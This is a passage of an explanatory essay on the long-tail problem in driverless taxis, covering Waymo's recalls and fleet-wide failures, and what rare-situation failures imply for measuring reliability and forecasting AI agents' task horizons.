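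The same article examines 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had run into the Waymo from behind. Only one crash involved a moving Waymo hitting somebody when it might share the blame. It struck a child near a school in Santa Monica at 6 mph after braking from 17 mph. Most of the other likely mistakes came from stopping in the wrong place or for too long. Stopping is usually sensible when the software can't work out what to do, but in some unusual situations it is dangerous. In Scottsdale, for example, a teenager got out of a Waymo travelling at 35 mph. The car braked hard, ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

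### School buses, floods and roadworks

When a company recalls its driverless taxis, it files a notice of the defect with NHTSA, then changes the software or restricts where the cars may go. The cars seldom need to go to a garage.

In autumn 2025, Waymo's taxis stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, but some drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded away its stop arm. American drivers meet this situation every school day. Waymo traced the fault to an August software update in the recall notice it filed with NHTSA that December, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses. The update changed how they predicted what other vehicles would do, so the software sometimes classified a waiting taxi as an obstruction to the bus and moved it on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.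 The recall covered 3,067 cars, all of which had corrected software by 17 November.

That may not have solved the problem. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report that a school district in Austin had tried and failed to help train the taxis to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes unwanted behavior hard to train out. The fault covered by the recall appeared only with the August update, so a shortage of school buses in the training data can't be the whole explanation. Two reasonable requirements, waiting for the bus and keeping out of its way, had conflicted.

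Flooding caused a different sort of failure. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. While it worked on a permanent remedy, it used weather restrictions and map changes to keep them away from roads likely to flood. About a month later, SFist (2026) reported that Waymo had suspended service in San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Atlanta because of extreme weather and trouble with cars entering flooded areas.

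Any one road seldom floods, but a company with taxis in several Texan cities should expect some floods. The incident supports Marcus's case for explicit rules better than the overturned trailer did, because perception worked here and a rule against driving into deep water would have had the right input. The rule would still have needed an estimate of the depth, since a car that stopped for every large puddle on a fast road would cause other crashes.

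Waymo's taxis have had the most trouble with roadworks. In April 2026, they drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven taxis in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said its software had failed to recognise the zones, or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On one such ride in May, the car sped up in the closed lane and wove past workers while police shouted at it to stop, and a passenger said it drove like a "frightened animal", according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a reprint of a New York Times report. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that none of the 13 incidents caused an injury.

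Waymo took its taxis off freeways and recalled 3,871 cars. New software was meant to recognise the zones better and slow the car when it might be in one. The taxis began returning to freeways on 25 June, nine days after Waymo started installing the update.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere and recalled 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet. Rivers reports no collisions or injuries, and no permanent remedy by the end of November. A second recall concerned taxis that failed to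 stay stopped for police hand signals, a problem Waymo had already addressed with an update. Waymo uses a vision-language model for this kind of scene.

Roadworks are common, and by October Waymo had known about this weakness for months. Koopman counts recurring surprises as a good sign, but here the same kind of surprise came back after the fix. One possible reason is that "construction zone" covers many different arrangements of cones, signs and trucks, so this common category has its own long tail. Another is that Waymo returned to freeways before the fix was good enough. It isn't clear from the recall notices which explanation is right.

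### One surprise for a whole fleet

Waymo's taxis share much of their software, so many of them can misread a row of cones in the same way, whereas human drivers usually make that mistake one at a time. This probably helps explain why the construction incidents came in clusters, and it makes some city-wide events much worse.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left nearly 1,600 Waymos frozen for at least two minutes, The Star reports. None of the three recalls that Waymo issued between then and the following summer addressed the problem. Drivers occasionally come across a dead traffic light, but a large part of a city rarely loses power at once, and the fleet's cars all faced the outage at the same time. Koopman wants operators to have enough remote staff for times when many cars need help at once, and to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes before they experience one. Taxis run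 by the Chinese service Apollo Go also shut down across Wuhan in April 2026, some of them on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that this seems to have caused several crashes.

San Francisco's 2026 Fourth of July fireworks were easier to foresee, and Waymo had prepared for them. It had an employee in the city's emergency centre, had agreed to limit where people could hail its cars, and had a team that could take manual control of stuck ones. Waymos still blocked junctions as the crowd of more than 100,000 tried to leave the waterfront. Some drivers sat behind the taxis for more than three hours, and several Waymos ran out of battery and needed towing. At least two drove over exploding fireworks, and one of those caught fire. Waymo's roadside staff eventually helped to clear the streets. The mayor asked California to set standards for driverless cars during major events.

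One passenger described a man lighting a firework in front of a taxi, which is unusual. Holiday crowds are common, though, and their dates are known in advance.

These events are relevant to Levesque's statistical argument, which depends on rare events being far worse than common ones. A fault that stops or misdirects thousands of cars at once might fit that description, though no single car crash does. The 271 million miles provide little evidence about this risk because they include only a handful of days on which most of a city's taxis faced the same unexpected situation.

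### A target and an excuse

Engineers treat edge cases as problems to find and fix. Franklin Trujillo, who leads Waymo's expansion into new cities, told the New York Times that the company wants its technology to handle edge cases "regardless if we've seen them before". Koopman complains that public relations staff call embarrassing incidents edge cases as a "deflection excuse", as if rare incidents didn't matter for safety.

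In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven straight into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" He called the fault a "functional insufficiency" and told developers to expect meetings by the end of the month to present their solutions.

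Emergency scenes may well be edge cases by Koopman's definition, which depends only on the training data. Matthew Raifman, who studies driverless cars at the University of California, Berkeley, said in The Star's article that some of these situations are edge cases for autonomous vehicles, "but not necessarily edge cases for transportation". The distinction matters for responsibility, because a developer can reasonably say it was surprised by something that hardly ever happens anywhere, but that is much harder to say when the situation is common and the gap is in data that the developer collected.

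### Fewer per mile, more in total

Waymo says the rate of edge cases is falling as it expands, while Koopman says expansion keeps exposing more of them. In The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*, he says a company with more than about a hundred cars can no longer ignore situations that used to be too rare to matter.

Both statements can be true, because Waymo is talking about a rate and Koopman about a total. The fleet grew from about 700 cars in early 2025 to nearly 4,000 by the summer of 2026. Even if each car had run into trouble half as often, the number of incidents would have almost tripled. In the unseen-share model, too, the total can rise while the rate falls.

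It is harder to establish whether the rate is falling, and Waymo's spokesperson gave the New York Times no figures. Recalls offer a crude check. The newspaper counted three for software problems between December 2025 and August 2026, as many as in the previous 22 months. But Waymo was also driving many more miles a month. Its published totals suggest about 150 million miles in the earlier period and 135 million in the later one, so recalls per mile hardly changed. Six recalls are too few to prove anything, and Waymo might file more of them for the same faults if it became more cautious. Still, they suggest that the headlines have overstated the deterioration, though they give little support to Waymo's claim of improvement.

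### Help from a distance

When a driverless car is unsure, remote staff can advise or direct it. Waymo says its cars use this remote assistance to get more information in "challenging or uncommon situations", and that it has helped the company expand safely. Koopman thinks robotaxis are not yet viable for general use without it, except under tight restrictions, and he describes today's services as a hybrid of computer and human driver. If he is right, Waymo's safety record can't show how well the learned system would handle rare situations alone.

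Koopman writes that four things have to go right for the hybrid to be safe:

1. The car has to recognise that it needs help. This is hard, because learned systems tend to be overconfident in situations for which they lack training. A taxi that doesn't recognise a construction zone has no reason to ask about it.
2. The remote assistant has to understand the scene, including what happened before the call. The car may have passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, or have something under its wheels.
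3. The assistant needs enough time and enough control over the car to resolve the problem. Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds, and a car at 60 mph covers half a mile in thirty.
4. The company has to contain the assistant's own mistakes. A car that asks whether a traffic light is green has no good way to check the answer, so training and monitoring have to keep such errors rare.

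On the evening of the Fourth of July, the third condition failed even though Waymo had prepared for it. The company had people who could move stuck cars, but they could do little for a car with a flat battery, and tow trucks couldn't get through the traffic.

US senator Ed Markey has investigated the remote operations of several driverless-car companies. In a letter asking NHTSA to do the same, Markey (2026) writes that the companies' policies and the qualifications they require of remote staff vary widely. Waymo's published safety data do not include how often its cars ask for help. Those figures would be better evidence than recalls of whether the rate of edge cases is falling. Requests per mile should drop as the cars improve, but they would also drop if the cars became more overconfident, so the public would also need to know how often a car should have asked for help and didn't.

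### Tesla's smaller record

Tesla has too few driverless taxis for a useful comparison. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that Tesla had 42 robotaxis in Texas, against Waymo's 577, and offered only a limited number of unsupervised rides. Tesla's safety monitors sometimes take the wheel when a car can't merge back into traffic. The company reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from that August to mid-March 2026. But Understanding AI points out that Tesla redacts nearly everything important in its crash reports, including the account of what happened.

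Tesla also publishes safety comparisons for Full Self-Driving, the system it sells to private owners, who must supervise it. Senator Markey's office objects that these compare Tesla's cars with the average American car, which is much older. It also objects that Tesla counts a crash only if the system was on at impact or within the five seconds before, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses thirty seconds. If a driver takes over in a strange situation and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla doesn't count the crash against the system.

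## What does the problem imply for judging reliability and forecasting AI?

An average weights each situation by how often it occurs, so the rarest situations barely affect it. Suppose a self-driving car handles 99.99 percent of encounters well, and its engineers then fix a fault that kills somebody once in ten million encounters. The car's score rises by 0.00001 percentage points, too little for a test of ordinary size to detect.

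An evaluator who cares about that fault has to count the failures themselves, and often there are none. Statisticians then use the rule of three. If a system gets through N independent trials without failing, its failure rate is, with 95 percent confidence, no higher than about 3/N. A system that fails with probability p has a (1 − p)ᴺ chance of getting through N trials without failing, which for small p is close to e^(−pN). That chance falls to 5 percent when pN equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3, so a system with a failure rate above 3/N would have had less than a 5 percent chance of a clean record.

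Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. At the 2024 American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death.

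Waymo's 271 million miles would be just enough if nobody had died in any crash involving its taxis. A single death, whoever was to blame, raises the upper bound on the death rate from 3/N to about 4.7/N, where N is the number of miles driven, and raises the required distance to nearly 400 million miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so injury rates can be judged after far fewer miles.

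The rule also assumes that the software and the roads stay the same. An update introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, so the miles driven before that update were no evidence about it. At its 2026 pace of roughly 16 million miles a month, Waymo would have to run one version unchanged for more than a year to reach 250 million miles. Most updates change little, and the older miles are surely some evidence, but how much is a matter of judgement. Miles driven in Phoenix are also weak evidence about how the cars will handle a flooded road in San Antonio. If a power cut confuses a thousand cars at once, the failures share a cause, so they are closer to one trial than to a thousand.

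### Noticing that a situation is new

A system doesn't have to handle every situation if it can recognize the ones it can't handle and then stop or ask. This is a separate ability from handling the situation. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the difference with two models that scored about the same on a test of obscure facts. o4-mini answered 24 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent. But o4-mini almost never declined to answer and got 75 percent wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent of the time and got 26 percent wrong. Even GPT-5-thinking-mini gave a wrong answer instead of declining on a third of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Both models are more than a year old, and current ones may do better.

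False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose one scene in 100,000 is truly new, and a detector catches 99 percent of new scenes but wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary ones. It will raise about a thousand false alarms for every new scene it catches. Sending each alarm to a person would require a large staff.

Something like this happened in the San Francisco power cut. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces Waymo's explanation that its taxis could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. The cars had detected the unusual situation and could mostly handle it, but their requests for confirmation helped to block the junctions. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they would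 ask less often. That will clear junctions faster, but it relies more on the cars' own decisions.

### How the driving forecasts turned out

Mitchell collected several predictions that self-driving cars would arrive by 2020. The Guardian predicted in a 2015 headline that its readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020. Business Insider expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by then, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised over a million within a year.

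Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020. But in the summer of 2026, its fleet still had only about one car for every 2,500 that Business Insider had expected by 2020. Its main American rival, Cruise, suspended operations in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors closed it a year later. The forecasters were roughly right about when the technology would first work somewhere, but they badly underestimated how long it would take to spread.

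Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, explained in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel why self-driving cars have taken so long. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986, and Karpathy had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo in about 2014. But he said there is a large gap between a demonstration and a product when failure has serious consequences. A system that works 90 percent of the time has one "nine", a system that works 99 percent of the time has two, and "every single nine is the same amount of work." He thought Tesla had got through two or three nines in his five years there, with more to go.

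If he is right, steady work cuts failures tenfold at regular intervals. That is more hopeful than the simple 1/k² model of rare situations, in which each tenfold cut in the unseen share takes a hundred times as much data. Both can hold only if developers keep getting much better at finding and using data. Demonstrating reliability also gets harder, because by the rule of three each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as many failure-free trials.

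Rodney Brooks's forecasts are unusually easy to check. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has promised to score them every January until 2050. In his 2026 scorecard he judged that they had held up pretty well, and that he had been a little too optimistic overall. Many of them say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so slow progress cannot prove them wrong. One example is his prediction that no freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021.

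Brooks made a riskier prediction in 2018, that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo was doing this in San Francisco by 2024. Brooks uses the label "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he said would take much longer but depend on human helpers whom the companies don't disclose. He is right that the helpers matter, but passengers are already getting the kind of ride he didn't expect before 2032.

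In the part of the scorecard headed "What I Nearly Got Wrong", he says that in 2018 he almost predicted when Bitcoin's price would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrency. He also admits that when he predicted the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, he made a good guess at the date but had no idea it would be language models.

Gary Marcus's forecasts are harder to score because he seldom dates them. His warning about edge cases in driving has held up better than his prediction about GPT-2. His clearest dated forecast came in May 2022, when he offered Musk a $100,000 bet on five things AI would be unable to do in 2029. The five were following a film, answering questions reliably about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning any written mathematical proof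 into a form that a computer can check. Marcus would lose if AI managed three of them.

The machine-checked proofs of 2026 make Marcus's last prediction look almost certain to fail. His kitchen prediction looks safer, and Brooks expects robot hands to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. The outcome of the novel and code predictions may depend on how a judge interprets "reliably" and "bug-free". Marcus has been better at forecasting how dependable a system would be than what it could do at all.

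### Long tasks and the odds of finishing them

Many forecasts about AI now concern agents, which carry out tasks with many steps. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, and one failure ruins the task, a 100-step task succeeds 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Small gains in reliability per step can therefore greatly increase the length of task an agent can finish.

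The evaluation group METR tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task it would be expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported up to 27 hours for public models on harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

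Forecasters have not repeated the mistake of 2020 here. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, put her median forecast for the end of the year at 24 hours. By March, after one model had reached about 12 hours, she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November figure is close to her original median, but the comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

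A car that succeeded only half the time would be too unreliable to ride in, and time horizons at higher reliability are much shorter. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent reliability but only 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to the forum post series *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR publishes no 99 percent figure because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

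A rough estimate is still possible. METR fits a curve in which the log odds of success fall linearly with the log of task length. Extending GPT-5's line through its two published points gives a 99 percent horizon of about half a minute, some 280 times shorter than its 50 percent horizon. If that ratio holds and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will reach 99 percent on tasks of a given length about two and a half years after they reach 50 percent. Each further nine (99.9 percent, then 99.99 percent) will take about another fifteen months. Karpathy described the same pattern of equal time for each nine from his years at Tesla, though here it follows from the shape of the curve and a steady rate of doubling.

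The estimate deserves little weight because it extends one 2025 model's curve far beyond the data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that the straight line fits short tasks poorly. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. The doubling time seems more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

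Results from ordinary work are lower. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete without help 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They manage 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 percent of complex coding for inference, which means running finished models. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that at 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's work are 33 times longer than the one OpenAI observes in-house and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which starts from a general index of ability, and some from real requests that were vague or impossible. But METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs.

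### Where the tail delays use

Patel raised several objections to Karpathy's use of driving as a guide. He argued that much of the decade went into basic perception and common sense, which newer models already have to some degree, so taking AI into a new occupation might be more like taking a working taxi service to a new city. He also said that copying software is far cheaper than building cars. Karpathy doubted the first point because language models still had many gaps, but he readily accepted the second, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical. He thought the comparison held for coding, since a bad mistake in important software can leak millions of people's personal data.

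Speed makes the long tail problem worse. Patel estimated that a human driver has an accident about every seven years. If agents did a year's worth of programming in a week, an equally careful agent would make a serious mistake about every seven weeks.

Yet coding agents spread quickly anyway. In the interview, Karpathy had compared them to elementary school pupils. In remarks quoted in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he said that things had "changed fundamentally" as of December, only two months later. Agents had not become as reliable as a taxi needs to be. Most programming simply tolerates mistakes that driving doesn't, and the same few conditions separate other kinds of work:

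| Work | Cost of one failure | Can anyone check the output before it matters? | Is a retry possible? | Can a person take over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Possibly a death | Only partly | Rarely | If there is time |
| Proving a theorem | Wasted computing | Yes, mechanically | Yes | Yes |
| Writing code before release | Usually small | Partly, with tests and review | Yes | Yes |
| Changing a live computer system | Possibly very large | Partly | Often not | Sometimes too late |
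| Choosing a research direction | Months of work | Hardly | Slowly | Yes |

Checking and retrying can improve reliability more than several years of work on the underlying system. In the 100-step task, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes the whole task 37 percent of the time. If a perfect check follows every step and the agent may retry once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, or once in 10,000 times. The agent then completes the whole task 99 percent of the time.

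That calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is often false. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries could help only with the mixed third, so even with a perfect checker, GPT-5 would have completed not much more than two thirds of the tasks. The persistent failures are another case of the long tail problem.

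Good checks are also scarce outside mathematics and code. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Automatic checks can also mislead. On METR tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers threw out at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

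People can change these conditions without waiting for better models. For example, a company can make an agent work on a copy of its database or require approval before anything goes live. Brooks argues that "More training doesn't make things better necessarily. Boxing things in does," so he expects most of the useful work on language models over the next decade to go into such restraints.

Human takeover is the most expensive of these protections because it uses the labour that automation was meant to save. Brooks thinks the rate of human intervention will determine whether driverless taxis are profitable. An office agent can wait overnight for an answer, so one person can supervise many of them, but a taxi stopped at a dead traffic light needs someone within seconds.
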